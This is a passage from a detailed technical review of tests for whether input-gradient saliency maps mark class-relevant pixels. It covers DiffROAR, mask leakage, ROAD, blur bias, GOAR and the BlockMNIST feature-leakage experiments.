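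On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, the standard ResNets had negative scores for $k$ below about 40%, clearly worse than both baselines. A new network learns to classify better from the tenth of a photograph's pixels with the smallest gradients than from the tenth with the largest. The lowest marks on the plots' vertical axes are −5 points for CIFAR-10 and −10 points for ImageNet-10, so the shortfall is several percentage points. Shah and colleagues call this a gross violation of assumption (A). That fairly describes the order of the pixels, which is reversed, but the top-ranked pixels were still useful, because networks retrained on a small fraction of either the top-ranked or the bottom-ranked pixels kept a good deal of accuracy.

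The main experiments don't show whether the ResNets failed because they are convolutional or because CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 contain photographs of varied scenes. They include no MLP trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-10 and no ResNet trained on SVHN or Fashion MNIST.

If the input gradients were just noise left over from the random starting weights, the top and bottom pixels should be equally informative, which would explain a score of zero but not a negative one. Shah and colleagues checked for leftover noise by comparing the gradients before and after standard training on all four datasets. After training, the gradients were at least ten times larger and uncorrelated with their earlier values, so the starting weights are an unlikely cause of the poor rankings. The explanation they favour is feature leakage, in which an image's gradient highlights places where other images have their informative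 parts.

### Robust models and the perturbation budget

Adversarial training moved the scores above zero on all four datasets. The robust MLPs had positive scores at every $k$ below 100%. On SVHN with $k$ = 10%, they scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than the standard MLP, whose score was also positive. The largest difference Shah and colleagues describe is for the SVHN network trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255. When only 5% of the values remained, the top-ranked ones gave about 40 points more accuracy than the bottom-ranked ones. With ten classes, random guessing and perfect accuracy are about 90 points apart, so this ranking separates informative from uninformative pixels well.

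The robust ResNets also had positive scores at the small fractions where the standard ones had negative scores. In example images, the top-ranked 15% of pixels for a robust ResNet18 tended to show the shape of a fruit or the face of a monkey, and the bottom-ranked 15% often left these parts out. For the standard ResNet18, the two sets of pixels looked much alike. Shah and colleagues offer these images only as an illustration.

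Scores rose with the perturbation budget used in training, for both norms and on all four datasets. Kim and colleagues had found the same trend with ROAR on a small CIFAR-10 network, using closely spaced budgets. The DiffROAR results cover more datasets and larger networks, but each curve of score against budget has only one or two points besides the standard model at zero. They support the claim that a larger budget helps within the range tested, but can't show where the improvement levels off or whether it reverses.

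The published versions of the abstract differ slightly on how strong the result is. Shah and colleagues write in the conference's online record that robust models "satisfy (A)", but in the paper itself that they do so "reasonably well". The weaker wording fits better, because a positive score means only that the top-ranked pixels outperform the bottom-ranked ones on average over the test set. A ranking can get a positive score even with many pixels out of place.

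### Other architectures and retraining settings

To see whether the ResNet results were peculiar to ResNets, Shah and colleagues repeated the test with three other convolutional architectures: DenseNet121, Inception V3 and VGG11. These are the approximate scores at $k$ = 20%, in percentage points:

| Architecture | Standard model | Robust model ($\ell_\infty$, $\varepsilon$ = 6/255) |
|---|---|---|
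| DenseNet121 | −5 | 15 |
| Inception V3 | 2 | 15 |
| VGG11 | 1 | 15 |

At this fraction, only the standard DenseNet121 ranked pixels in the wrong order. The other two standard models were close to a random ranking, and differences of one or two points may just be variation between training runs. The difference between standard and robust models therefore carries over to other convolutional networks much better than the negative scores do. The discussion of this check doesn't name the dataset, so the exact figures are hard to compare with the ResNet curves.

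The retraining itself could also have produced the negative scores. If the pixels with the largest gradients were just as informative but harder to learn from, a network retrained on them might fall short of the accuracy it could have reached with better settings, which would make the score negative. On CIFAR-10, Shah and colleagues lowered the learning rate (the size of each training step) from 0.1 to 0.01, the weight decay (the penalty on large weights) from 0.0001 to zero, and the momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) from 0.9 to zero.

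In every case, the standard models had negative scores for $k$ below about 30% to 40%, and the robust models had positive ones. A larger budget still raised the score at most values of $k$. It's reassuring that varying these obvious settings didn't change this pattern, but the check covers only one dataset and doesn't rule out that another way of training would extract more from the top-ranked pixels.

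### Adding the same function to every logit

The rankings in the main experiments come from the gradient of a logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, object to all such rankings because one can change the logit gradients arbitrarily without changing any prediction. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same differentiable function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities, the loss and the predicted class unchanged, whatever $g$ is. But it changes the gradient of each logit by $\nabla g(x)$.

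Take a classifier with two inputs and the logits

$$S_1 = x_1, \qquad S_2 = -x_1$$

The classifier predicts class 1 when $x_1$ is positive and ignores $x_2$. At the point (0.5, 0.3), the logits are 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of class 1 is 0.731. The gradient of $S_1$ is (1, 0), which correctly ranks $x_1$ first.

Adding $100x_2$ to both logits changes them to 30.5 and 29.5 at the same point, but the probability of class 1 is still 0.731. The new classifier makes the same predictions as the old one on every input. However, the gradient of $S_1$ is now (1, 100), so the ranking puts $x_2$ first even though it has no effect on the prediction.

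If the true class is the sign of $x_1$, the two classes are equally common, and $x_2$ is unrelated to the class, the DiffROAR score at $k$ = 50% falls from +0.50 to −0.50. A negative score could therefore reflect only a term shared by the logits, which doesn't affect how the model classifies.

The gradient of the loss doesn't have this problem. The cross-entropy loss for the correct class $i$ is $\ell_i = -S_i + \log \sum_j \exp S_j$, and its gradient is

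$$\nabla \ell_i = -\nabla S_i + \sum_j P_j \nabla S_j$$

where $P_j$ is the softmax probability of class $j$. Adding $g$ to every logit changes the first term by $-\nabla g$ and the second by $\sum_j P_j \nabla g$. The probabilities add up to one, so the second change is $+\nabla g$ and the two cancel. For the example, with class 1 correct, the loss gradients before and after are

$$-(1, 0) + 0.731\,(1, 0) + 0.269\,(-1, 0) = (-0.538,\; 0)$$
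$$-(1, 100) + 0.731\,(1, 100) + 0.269\,(-1, 100) = (-0.538,\; 0)$$

Both rank $x_1$ first, and both give a DiffROAR score of +0.50.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, showed the effect on a VGG19 pretrained on ImageNet. They summed the activations at the top left position of its last pooling layer across all channels, multiplied the sum by ten, and added the result to every logit. This left the output probabilities unchanged. But when they used GradCAM on the logits to locate a football in a photograph, the heatmap moved to the upper left corner. The same happened for a different class in the same photograph and for a picture of a dog. Heatmaps computed from the softmax probabilities didn't change.

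In that demonstration they added the shared term on purpose. How much the objection matters for DiffROAR depends on whether ordinary training produces one. Lerma and Lucas point out that the loss has zero slope with respect to a shared term, so the loss does not push training to remove one that happens to be there. In an earlier paper, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), they note that training a network twice could in principle produce models with the same outputs and very different logit gradients. Adversarial training does not remove the problem, because a shared term leaves its worst-case loss unchanged too.

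There is some reason to expect the shared term to be small in the networks that Shah and colleagues trained. The term comes from the average of the last layer's weights over the classes. The loss pushes the weights for the correct class one way and those for the other classes the opposite way, and these pushes add up to zero, so the loss doesn't change the average. The average starts out random, and the penalty on large weights shrinks it. This argument concerns only the last layer, and the shared term would still need to be measured.

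Shah and colleagues also measured DiffROAR with loss gradients, using ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet18 on ImageNet-10. The standard models again had negative scores, for $k$ below 30%. The robust models had positive scores at every $k$ below 100%, and the scores again rose with the perturbation budget. The paper doesn't cite the objection about a shared term, but this check is a good reply to it, because no shared term can affect the loss-gradient rankings and the results are nearly the same. At most, a shared term might explain why the range of $k$ with negative scores is slightly wider with logit gradients (up to 40% instead of 30%).

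Srinivas and Fleuret don't regard loss gradients as safe in general, and give the example of adding a very fine ripple, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon$ = 0.001 and $m$ = 10,000, the loss at any point changes by no more than 0.001, but the slope can change by as much as 10. So two models with almost identical losses can have very different loss gradients. Unlike the shared logit term, this ripple slightly changes the function the model computes. The gradient then describes that function correctly, but at a scale too fine to matter, which is an extreme case of the Taylor approximation's weakness from the first section.

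They also warn that the loss and its gradient are close to zero when the model is very confident, so a little noise from training can dominate the gradient. This may apply to Shah and colleagues' networks, some of which may have trained until the average loss fell below 0.001, where the typical probability of the correct class is about 0.999. A small gradient isn't a problem in itself, because scaling every entry equally leaves the ranking unchanged. If noise dominated, the expected score would be near zero. Standard ResNets scored below zero, so noise could have weakened the pattern but is unlikely to have created it.

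### Signed gradients

Signed gradients complicated the original ROAR results by placing large negative values at the bottom of the ranking, as the previous section described. Shah and colleagues also ran DiffROAR with a signed ranking. They multiplied each gradient entry by the sign of its input value and ranked the products from highest to lowest. To a first approximation, replacing a value $x_i$ with zero changes the logit by $-x_i g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient entry, so blanking the value lowers the logit if the product is positive and raises it if the product is negative.

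The appendix gives conflicting accounts of the results for signed logit gradients. Its introduction says that they do not satisfy assumption (A) for standard or robust models, but the section on the experiment says that the main findings extend to signed gradients. According to that section, the standard MLP on Fashion MNIST did no better than random, while robust MLPs had positive scores at every $k$ below 100%. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with $k$ below 50%, signed gradients of the standard model did better than absolute ones, and the robust models did better still. The second account is probably right, because it describes curves for specific models, while the introduction gives only a one-line summary.

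If so, the gradient's sign carries some information in standard ResNets that is lost when taking the absolute value. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring the gradients, which also removes the sign, slightly improved the ROAR result on ImageNet. The two findings don't directly conflict, because DiffROAR compares the top-ranked pixels with the bottom-ranked ones, not with random pixels.

### Scoring without retraining

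Retraining takes by far the most computing in DiffROAR. Shah and colleagues tested whether they could use the original network to evaluate the masked images instead. As with retraining, standard ResNets violated assumption (A) and robust ResNets satisfied it. But standard and robust MLPs both satisfied it, including those for which retraining had shown no advantage over random. Shah and colleagues attributed the inconsistency to the masked images being unlike anything in the original training set, especially at small $k$, and kept retraining in the main experiments.

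Comparing standard with robust models this way can also mislead, because a robust model may tolerate damaged images better whichever pixels are missing. Its score would then reflect that tolerance as well as the quality of its ranking. Srinivas and Fleuret faced this problem when comparing four ResNets trained differently on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. They blanked the lowest-ranked pixels and measured how much accuracy fell. They first tested each network's ranking on that same network, then tested all four rankings on the ordinary ResNet so that tolerance of damage was the same throughout.

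One of the four networks was trained with a penalty on the size of its input gradients. Its ranking of the unimportant pixels worked better on the ordinary ResNet than the ResNet's own gradients did. Although that network wasn't adversarially trained, the result agrees with DiffROAR in that restraining the input gradient during training can produce a better ranking, even for a network trained without that restraint. DiffROAR computes its score from new networks, so the original model's tolerance of damaged images doesn't affect it. However, it assumes that the new networks learn the same features as the original one.

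*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) examines whether retraining is always necessary and finds that networks differ greatly in how well they tolerate missing regions. It compares a ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of square patches. Both networks were trained on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10, with the images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. As random 16-by-16 patches were removed, the ResNet soon changed its predictions, while the transformer kept most of its predictions even when large parts of the image were gone. The pattern was similar on ImageNet. A test without retraining might therefore be more trustworthy for transformers than for the convolutional networks that Shah and colleagues studied.

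### Vision transformers and other later networks

The convolutional architectures in the DiffROAR experiments all date from 2014 to 2016. As of October 2026, no repeat of DiffROAR on vision transformers or other later architectures has been found, though one may exist, so it is unknown whether a standard transformer's gradients would rank the more discriminative pixels higher, rank them lower or give no useful ranking.

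Newer work does test saliency maps on such networks, but with other measures. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compares a new attribution method with Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and several others on ImageNet. Its networks include several vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design. The tests delete the top-ranked pixels step by step and record the probability that the network gives to the target class. One test, ROAD, fills the gaps with plausible values instead of a constant, so that the altered image looks more like a real one and retraining is less necessary. Bhusal and colleagues also use ROAD as their pixel-removal score for adversarially trained networks.

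These tests take much less compute than DiffROAR and use the same network that produced the gradient map. But they measure how that network responds when pixels are removed, not how much class information a new network could find in the pixels with the largest gradients compared with those with the smallest. They therefore can't replace the missing repeat.

Repeating DiffROAR on transformers would also require accounting for the shape of the masks. The transformer in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* performed well when whole patches were missing and the remaining ones were intact. DiffROAR instead blanks individual colour values across the image. At $k$ = 5%, a 16-by-16 patch would keep on average only about 38 of its 768 values, and hardly any patch would be intact.

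## Do removal tests measure what they claim to?

ROAR and DiffROAR both use the accuracy of a retrained network to measure how much class information the remaining pixels carry. But the network also receives the pattern of blanked pixels, which varies between images because each image has its own pixel ranking. If that pattern depends on the class, the network can learn to predict the class from it.

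### Mask leakage

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that a network can recognise the class from the positions of the blanked pixels alone. This effect, called mask leakage, is a fault of the test, unlike feature leakage, which is a property of the gradients.

Their analysis uses mutual information, $I(X;C)$, which is the average number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about the class $C$. With two equally common classes, $X$ provides one bit if it determines the class. Mutual information limits the best possible accuracy to a range. For these two classes, half a bit means the best possible accuracy is between 75% and 89%.

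Let $M$ be the mask and $x'$ the image after someone has filled the blanks. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\,|\,M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\,|\,x')$$

The left side is all the class information that a retrained network can use. The first term on the right, which the test should measure, is the class information the filled image adds once the mask is known. The second term is the class information in the mask alone. The third is the class information the mask would still add once the filled image is known. If the blanks are easy to spot, the filled image already shows the mask, so the third term is zero and all the class information in the mask counts towards the result.

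Rong and colleagues give the example of a ranking that blanks pixels from the top of the image down for one class and from the bottom up for the other. Suppose each image is a column of four pixels with random values unrelated to the class, so no classifier can do better than 50% on the intact images. After half the pixels are blanked, images of the first class have two blanks at the top and images of the second have two at the bottom. The first term is zero, the second is one bit and the third is zero, so a retrained network can reach 100% by using the position of the blanks, even though the remaining values are noise.

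Real rankings can similarly reveal the class, because the gradient usually depends on which class the model predicts. In the extreme case of a linear classifier, ranking pixels by the gradient of the predicted class's logit produces one mask per class, so the mask reveals the prediction exactly.

Rong and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by training a ResNet-18 on masks alone, with no colour values. The masks came from eight attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop and three averaged versions of each, including SmoothGrad. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with about 85% for the original network on intact images and 10% for guessing. They also trained a small network to classify each pixel as original or fill. When the fill was a constant, this network made almost no mistakes, so the third term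 must be close to zero.

None of the eight methods was the plain gradient, and none of the networks was adversarially trained, so the size of the effect for DiffROAR's masks is unknown. The effect could well be large for robust models, because their largest gradients tend to trace the object's outline. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the shape of an object mask is itself useful for predicting the class.

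### Filling the gaps from neighbouring pixels

The remedy that Rong and colleagues propose is to make the filled pixels hard to spot. Their method, noisy linear imputation, sets each deleted pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If the direct neighbours are 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 and the diagonal ones are 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, the fill is 2.4/6 + 2.4/12 = 0.6. If some neighbours are also missing, their values are unknowns in the equation, and the method solves the equations for all missing pixels together. Finally, it adds a little random noise so that a network can't detect filled pixels as exact averages. The method relies on neighbouring pixels being similar. On CIFAR-10, direct neighbours have a correlation of 0.89.

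Filling the removed pixels by noisy linear imputation instead of with a constant made the results much more consistent. A good attribution method should do well whether the top-ranked or the bottom-ranked pixels are removed first. With retraining, the rankings of the eight methods under these two orders had a rank correlation of −0.01 for the constant fill and 0.61 for noisy linear imputation. Retraining also changed the rankings less. The correlation between the rankings of the methods with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the top-ranked pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the bottom-ranked pixels were removed first.

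Rong and colleagues therefore proposed ROAD ("remove and debias"), a removal test without retraining. Scoring one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR on the same hardware.

ROAD was less consistent on Food-101. The correlation between the two removal orders rose from −0.26 to 0.26 with retraining but fell from 0.32 to −0.03 without it, and ROAD doesn't retrain. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' curves are often very close on this dataset, so small differences can change how the methods rank. ROAD results on Food-101 may still depend heavily on which pixels are removed first.

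Researchers still use ROAD to check for mask leakage. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) applies it to three ImageNet classifiers with "a fixed imputer". If that imputer fills removed pixels with a constant, the check omits the part of ROAD that hides the mask.

### Mask leakage and the DiffROAR score

DiffROAR subtracts the accuracy of one retrained network from that of another, so mask leakage cancels out if it helps both networks equally. In the example with four random pixels, the top mask and the bottom mask each reveal the class, so both networks reach 100% accuracy and the score is zero.

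A more general argument, which neither Rong and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues make, follows from the definitions when $k$ = 50%. The top and bottom masks are then complements, so each determines the other and both carry exactly the same class information. If the blanks are easy to spot in both sets of images, the mask terms cancel, and any difference in mutual information comes from the pixel values. The masks could still cause the accuracies to differ, since a network may recognise an outline on an empty background more easily than an outline-shaped gap.

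This argument doesn't cover the most striking DiffROAR results. The standard ResNets scored below zero only when $k$ was under about 40%, and the robust SVHN network had its 40-point lead at $k = 5\%$. At those fractions the two masks aren't complements, so one may reveal more about the class than the other.

The accuracies that Rong and colleagues published for CIFAR-10 allow a rough check, because they cover both removal orders. They give full figures for two methods, from which these DiffROAR scores follow, in percentage points:

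| Ranking | $k$ | Constant fill | Noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 10% | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| | 30% | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| | 50% | 6.4 | 13.8 |
| Guided Backprop with SmoothGrad | 10% | −4.7 | 0.7 |
| | 30% | −3.8 | 0.3 |
| | 50% | −3.5 | −0.7 |

The constant fill hid part of a real advantage for the top-ranked pixels under Integrated Gradients. For Guided Backprop, it produced a negative score that almost disappeared with a fill that concealed the mask. Rong and colleagues also filled the gaps with a generative network, and the Guided Backprop scores were again within one point of zero. The masks carry equal information at 50%, so the score changes there arise either because the networks use one mask better than the other or because the pixel values repeat the mask's information to different degrees.

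The spurious Guided Backprop scores are about as large as the negative scores of the standard ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. Mask leakage might therefore explain the ResNet50 scores, but the comparison doesn't prove this because the attribution methods differ. The test that found a reversed order in standard ResNets should be repeated with noisy linear imputation, which Shah and colleagues don't report. The positive scores of robust models seem less likely to come from mask leakage, because they are mostly larger and because hiding the mask raised the score in the one clearly positive case above.

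### Replacing zeros with noise

Shah and colleagues argue that the choice of fill can't affect DiffROAR, because they apply the same removal operation to every image regardless of class, and retraining lets the new network adapt to the altered images. To check this, they filled the removed pixels on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise instead of zeros and report that the results didn't change.

The argument addresses the concern that masked images look strange, but not mask leakage. The same operation is applied to every image, but at different positions, and those positions reveal the class.

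The noise check is also only a partial answer, because a network may still be able to distinguish noise pixels by how little they resemble the pixels around them. Direct neighbours in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so they typically differ by 0.47 times the overall spread of pixel values. A noise pixel with the same spread typically differs from a neighbour by 1.41 times the spread, which is three times as much. A convolutional network compares nearby pixels in its first layer, so it could learn to detect this difference.

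Noise should hide the mask better when $k$ is small. If only a scattered tenth of the values are original, most of them are surrounded by noise and look much like it. So if mask leakage alone caused the negative scores at small $k$, one might expect the noise to have changed them at least slightly. This somewhat supports Shah and colleagues. But they give no figures for the check and don't state how strong the noise was, and Rong and colleagues didn't test a Gaussian noise fill, so it is unclear how well such noise hides a real mask.

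### Why blurred maps score better

The shape of the mask affects how much deleting pixels lowers accuracy, even if the mask reveals nothing about the class. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* argues that ROAR rewards blurred maps, whether or not blurring makes them more faithful to the model.

Their starting point is the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. If someone processes a signal without any further access to its source, the result can't contain more information about the source than the signal did. Here the source $Z$ is the model together with the attribution method, the signal $A$ is the attribution map for an image $X$, and $\tilde{A}$ is the map after blurring:

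$$I(Z;\tilde{A}\,|\,X) \le I(Z;A\,|\,X)$$

Blurring can therefore never add information about the model. If it improves the ROAR score, the improvement must come from something else.

A two-pixel example from the paper shows how this can happen. Each pixel is 0 or 1 at random, and the class is the value of the first pixel. The attribution map is (2, 1) or (1, 2) with equal probability, depending on $Z$. ROAR deletes the top-ranked pixel. A retrained network can only guess the class when the first pixel is deleted, but can read it from the first pixel when the second is deleted, so its accuracy averages 75%.

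Suppose we now replace the map's two entries with their sum and a number slightly below it. The new map is always (3, 2.9), whatever $Z$ is, so it contains no information about the model. But ROAR then always deletes the first pixel, and accuracy falls to 50%, which is a better score.

How much this matters depends on what the score is used for. The example shows that a good ROAR score does not prove that a map reflects the model. But the first pixel is the informative one, so the score still correctly indicates where the class information lies, and DiffROAR measures class information in the same way.

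The practical evidence concerns shape. On CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, Song and colleagues compared deleting randomly scattered pixels with deleting one random rectangle of the same total area. Neither uses a model. These are the accuracies after retraining, in per cent:

| Share deleted | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.6 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 62.0 |
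| One rectangle | 65.9 | 43.8 | 28.2 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

Deleting a rectangle does far more damage than deleting scattered pixels, probably because a network can fill in small gaps but not a missing head or wing. Blurring a map clumps its highest values together, so deleting the pixels they mark is more like deleting a rectangle.

Song and colleagues then filtered nine kinds of map on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CUB-200. They used a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel, or a maximum filter, which replaces each value with the largest in its 3-by-3 neighbourhood. They deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, which gives 81 comparisons for each filter. The Gaussian blur lowered accuracy after retraining in 76 of them and the maximum filter in 74. Under ROAD the counts were 78 and 76, so hiding the mask doesn't remove the bias. The main exception was GradCAM, whose maps are already coarse.

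They also measured each mask's total variation, which is low when the mask consists of a few large patches and high when it is speckled. Before any blurring, total variation alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences in ROAR accuracy between attribution methods, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels deleted. This is only a correlation, and smoother maps might also be better maps. The blurring experiment is stronger evidence because it changes the map's smoothness without changing the model.

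### Smooth gradients in robust models

This bias could affect the comparison between standard and robust models if robust models have smoother gradient maps, and there is some evidence that they do. *SAM* (2020), a study of how much attribution methods depend on their settings, describes the gradient maps of robust classifiers as smooth, with the outline of a goblet visible in one example. It also found that a robust model's map changes much less when noise is added to the image. The rank correlation between the maps before and after was about 36 times as high as for standard models. But that figure measures how stable a map is under noise, and the blur bias depends on how alike neighbouring pixels are within one map.

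Smoothness could raise a DiffROAR score by averaging out noise in the ranking. Suppose gradients have an average size of 1.1 on the object and 1.0 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 1. An object pixel then outranks a background pixel only 53% of the time, so the top and bottom masks contain nearly the same share of the object. Averaging each value over a 5-by-5 square with independent noise reduces the standard deviation to 0.2, and the object pixel then outranks the background pixel 64% of the time. The ranking separates object from background better, even though the averaged map contains no new information about the model.

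Adversarial training might therefore raise DiffROAR scores mainly by smoothing the gradients. To test this, one could blur a standard model's gradients and run DiffROAR on the blurred maps. If the scores came close to those of robust models, smoothing would explain most of the difference. If they stayed near zero or became more negative, robust gradients would have to contain better information about where the object is.

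As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run DiffROAR on blurred standard gradients, though one may exist. Song and colleagues ran half of this test. Their blurring experiments include plain gradients but delete only the top-ranked pixels, and the paper describes no adversarially trained models.

Two results suggest that smoothness isn't the whole explanation. Kim and colleagues found smooth gradients only in networks trained with $\ell_2$ budgets, yet the network with the 40-point DiffROAR score was trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget. That network is also an MLP, so it should be worse than a convolutional network at filling in scattered holes. The missing experiment is still needed, especially for the ResNets.

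### Pixel coordinates and all-or-nothing deletion

Park and colleagues object that ROAR and ROAD depend on describing an image by its pixels. Suppose two images differ only in two pixels, by the same amount in each. Making the images identical requires erasing both pixels. But if we describe the images by the sum and difference of those two pixel values, they differ only in the sum, so erasing that one number is enough. The number of deletions therefore depends on the description, even though the geometry is the same.

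They also object that a pixel keeps all its information until it is removed, so a retrained network can rely on whatever pixels are left. In one test, each data point had 64 values, all centred on 1 in one class and on −1 in the other, with a variance of 0.3, so a single value identifies the class about 97% of the time. They took the input gradient, which is correct here, and mixed in increasing amounts of random noise. ROAR and ROAD gave the same result however much noise the ranking contained.

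Their alternative, GOAR, changes all the pixels a little at a time. It works as follows:

1. Compute the attribution map $v$ for each image $x$.
2. Shift the image by a chosen amount in the opposite direction, to $x - v$.
3. Add a little noise, and use a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise from images) to turn the result back into a realistic image.
4. Retrain a classifier on the shifted images, and count how many images it has misclassified at any strength of shift so far.

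Step 3 prevents a problem similar to mask leakage. Without it, the retrained network learned grid-like patterns that the shift had added to the images, and every attribution method scored worse than a random one. When the step was included, GOAR distinguished the noisy maps from the accurate ones in the 64-value test.

The objection about coordinates is weak when applied to DiffROAR, because Assumption (A) concerns individual pixel values, and Park and colleagues accept that erasing pixels is reasonable when the aim is to rank them. The objection about deletion does apply, because redundant pixels can pull a good ranking's score towards zero, but redundancy doesn't explain a negative score.

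Shah and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but robust models got clearly positive scores on all four of their datasets, so none of the datasets is redundant enough to make every ranking fail. On Fashion MNIST, for instance, the standard network's ranking tied with a random one, but a robust network's ranking of the same images did better, so redundancy alone can't explain the tie.

### What the retrained networks learn

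Shah and colleagues consider the major limitation to be that a retrained network may not use the same features as the original. For example, a classifier might recognise aeroplanes only by the blue sky around them, so its gradients would be large on the sky and small on the aeroplane. But a new network trained on the low-gradient pixels would receive the aeroplane itself and might do better than one trained on the sky. If it did, DiffROAR would be negative, even though the gradients accurately reflected what the original classifier relied on.

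"Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?" defends the assumption that the new networks learn features similar to the original's by citing studies in which networks with the same architecture learned similar features in different training runs. That evidence is reasonable for networks trained on the same images, but DiffROAR trains the new networks on images with up to 95% of the values missing. The evidence is also weaker for robust models, because the new networks are trained only to be accurate on masked images, not to withstand attacks, and ordinary training can favour features that adversarial training discourages.

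Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, make this a general objection to ROAR and DiffROAR. They argue that a test of an explanation must not change the model, because otherwise a poor result could come from either the explanation or the change. In their own test, they plant a backdoor by training the network to give a chosen answer whenever a particular trigger pattern appears in the image. The trigger's pixels are then known to control the answer, so a good attribution method should rank them highly.

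The objection weakens DiffROAR more as a test of assumption (A), which is about relevance to the original model, than as a test of whether large gradients mark pixels with class information. Shah and colleagues accept that it makes a conclusive test on ordinary photographs difficult, so they also built a dataset in which the location of the class information is known in advance.

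## BlockMNIST: images in which the informative half is known

Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the location of the class information is known, so they could check gradient maps without deleting pixels or retraining models. Each image has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. The signal block is a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, and the digit determines the class. The null block is a square patch of horizontal, vertical and slanted lines that looks the same in both classes. Each block is equally likely to be on top.

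The design imitates two properties of ordinary photographs. The object can appear in different parts of the image, and the background contains edges that resemble the object's but don't reveal the class.

Using whole images removes two of the doubts about DiffROAR, that the mask could reveal the class and that a retrained network might not rely on the same features as the original.

Standard and robust models both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. The patch is unrelated to the class, so a model can only be this accurate if it reads the digit. A network could still use the patch's position to locate the digit. To test this, Shah and colleagues set every pixel in the half with the patch to zero, and the predictions stayed the same on almost every image. If assumption (A) holds, the largest gradients should therefore be in the half with the digit.

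### Where the gradients fall

The standard networks, an MLP and a ResNet18, had large gradients in both halves of the image. The adversarially trained versions had large gradients on the digit and very small ones on the patch. Their $\ell_2$ budgets were 2 for the ResNet18 and 4 for the MLP, although the labels in one figure swap the two. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 2 can turn four pixels from black to white, and a budget of 4 can turn sixteen.

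Shah and colleagues also measured the share of the top-ranked pixels that fall in the null block:

$$\text{null share}(k) = \frac{\text{number of top-ranked pixels in the null block}}{\text{number of top-ranked pixels}}$$

Here $k$ is the fraction of pixels that count as top-ranked. They averaged the share of top-ranked pixels in the null block over the test images, for values of $k$ from 2.5% to 30%, or 39 to 470 of an image's 1,568 pixels. At small $k$, a perfect ranking would place almost none of its top-ranked pixels in the null block. The share for a random ranking would be 50%, because the null block is half of the image.

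The share was much larger for standard models than for robust ones. Shah and colleagues show it only in bar charts, without printed values. The vertical axes are marked up to 40% for the ResNet18 and 50% for the MLP, so the standard models' shares probably reached about those levels. If so, the standard MLP's ranking was little better than random at some values of $k$, while the standard ResNet18's ranking still somewhat favoured the digit half.

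The measure is coarse because it counts every pixel in the signal block as correct, including black corners that no digit covers. A low null share therefore shows only that the ranking picks the correct half of the image.

### The feature leakage hypothesis

Shah and colleagues' explanation is feature leakage, in which an image's gradient highlights both its own discriminative features and the places where other images have theirs. When the digit is at the bottom, the gradient is also large at the top because many other images have their digit there.

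A toy classifier shows how this can happen even though blanking the patch changes nothing. Let $a$ be the evidence for a 1 over a 0 in the top half, and $b$ the evidence in the bottom half. A clear 1 counts as +1, a clear 0 as −1 and the patch as 0. The classifier computes

$$f = a + b$$

and predicts 1 if the result is positive. An image with a 1 on top and the patch below has $f = 1 + 0 = 1$. Blanking the patch leaves $b$ at 0, so the prediction stays the same. But $f$ rises as steeply with $b$ as it does with $a$, so the gradient is equally large in both halves. The next section describes a network with a single, infinitely wide hidden layer, for which Shah and colleagues prove that leakage of this kind occurs.

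They tested the hypothesis with a second dataset, BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always on top and the patch below. If leakage is the cause, the gradient on the patch should shrink, because no image has a digit at the bottom. As predicted, the standard MLP and ResNet18 trained on these images had large gradients on the digit and small ones on the patch, and their null shares were much lower than on BlockMNIST.

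This is good evidence because the digits, the patch and the architectures were the same as before. Adebayo and colleagues had shown that even an untrained filter can produce a gradient map that traces edges. But the patch has the same edges in both datasets, so edges alone can't explain why its gradients are large in one and small in the other.

The patch appears to be identical in every image, so fixing it at the bottom in BlockMNIST-Top also makes the lower half constant, unlike in BlockMNIST. The gradients there may be small because no digit appears there, or because nothing there changes. A version with the digit always on top and varied but uninformative pictures below would separate these explanations, but Shah and colleagues don't report one.

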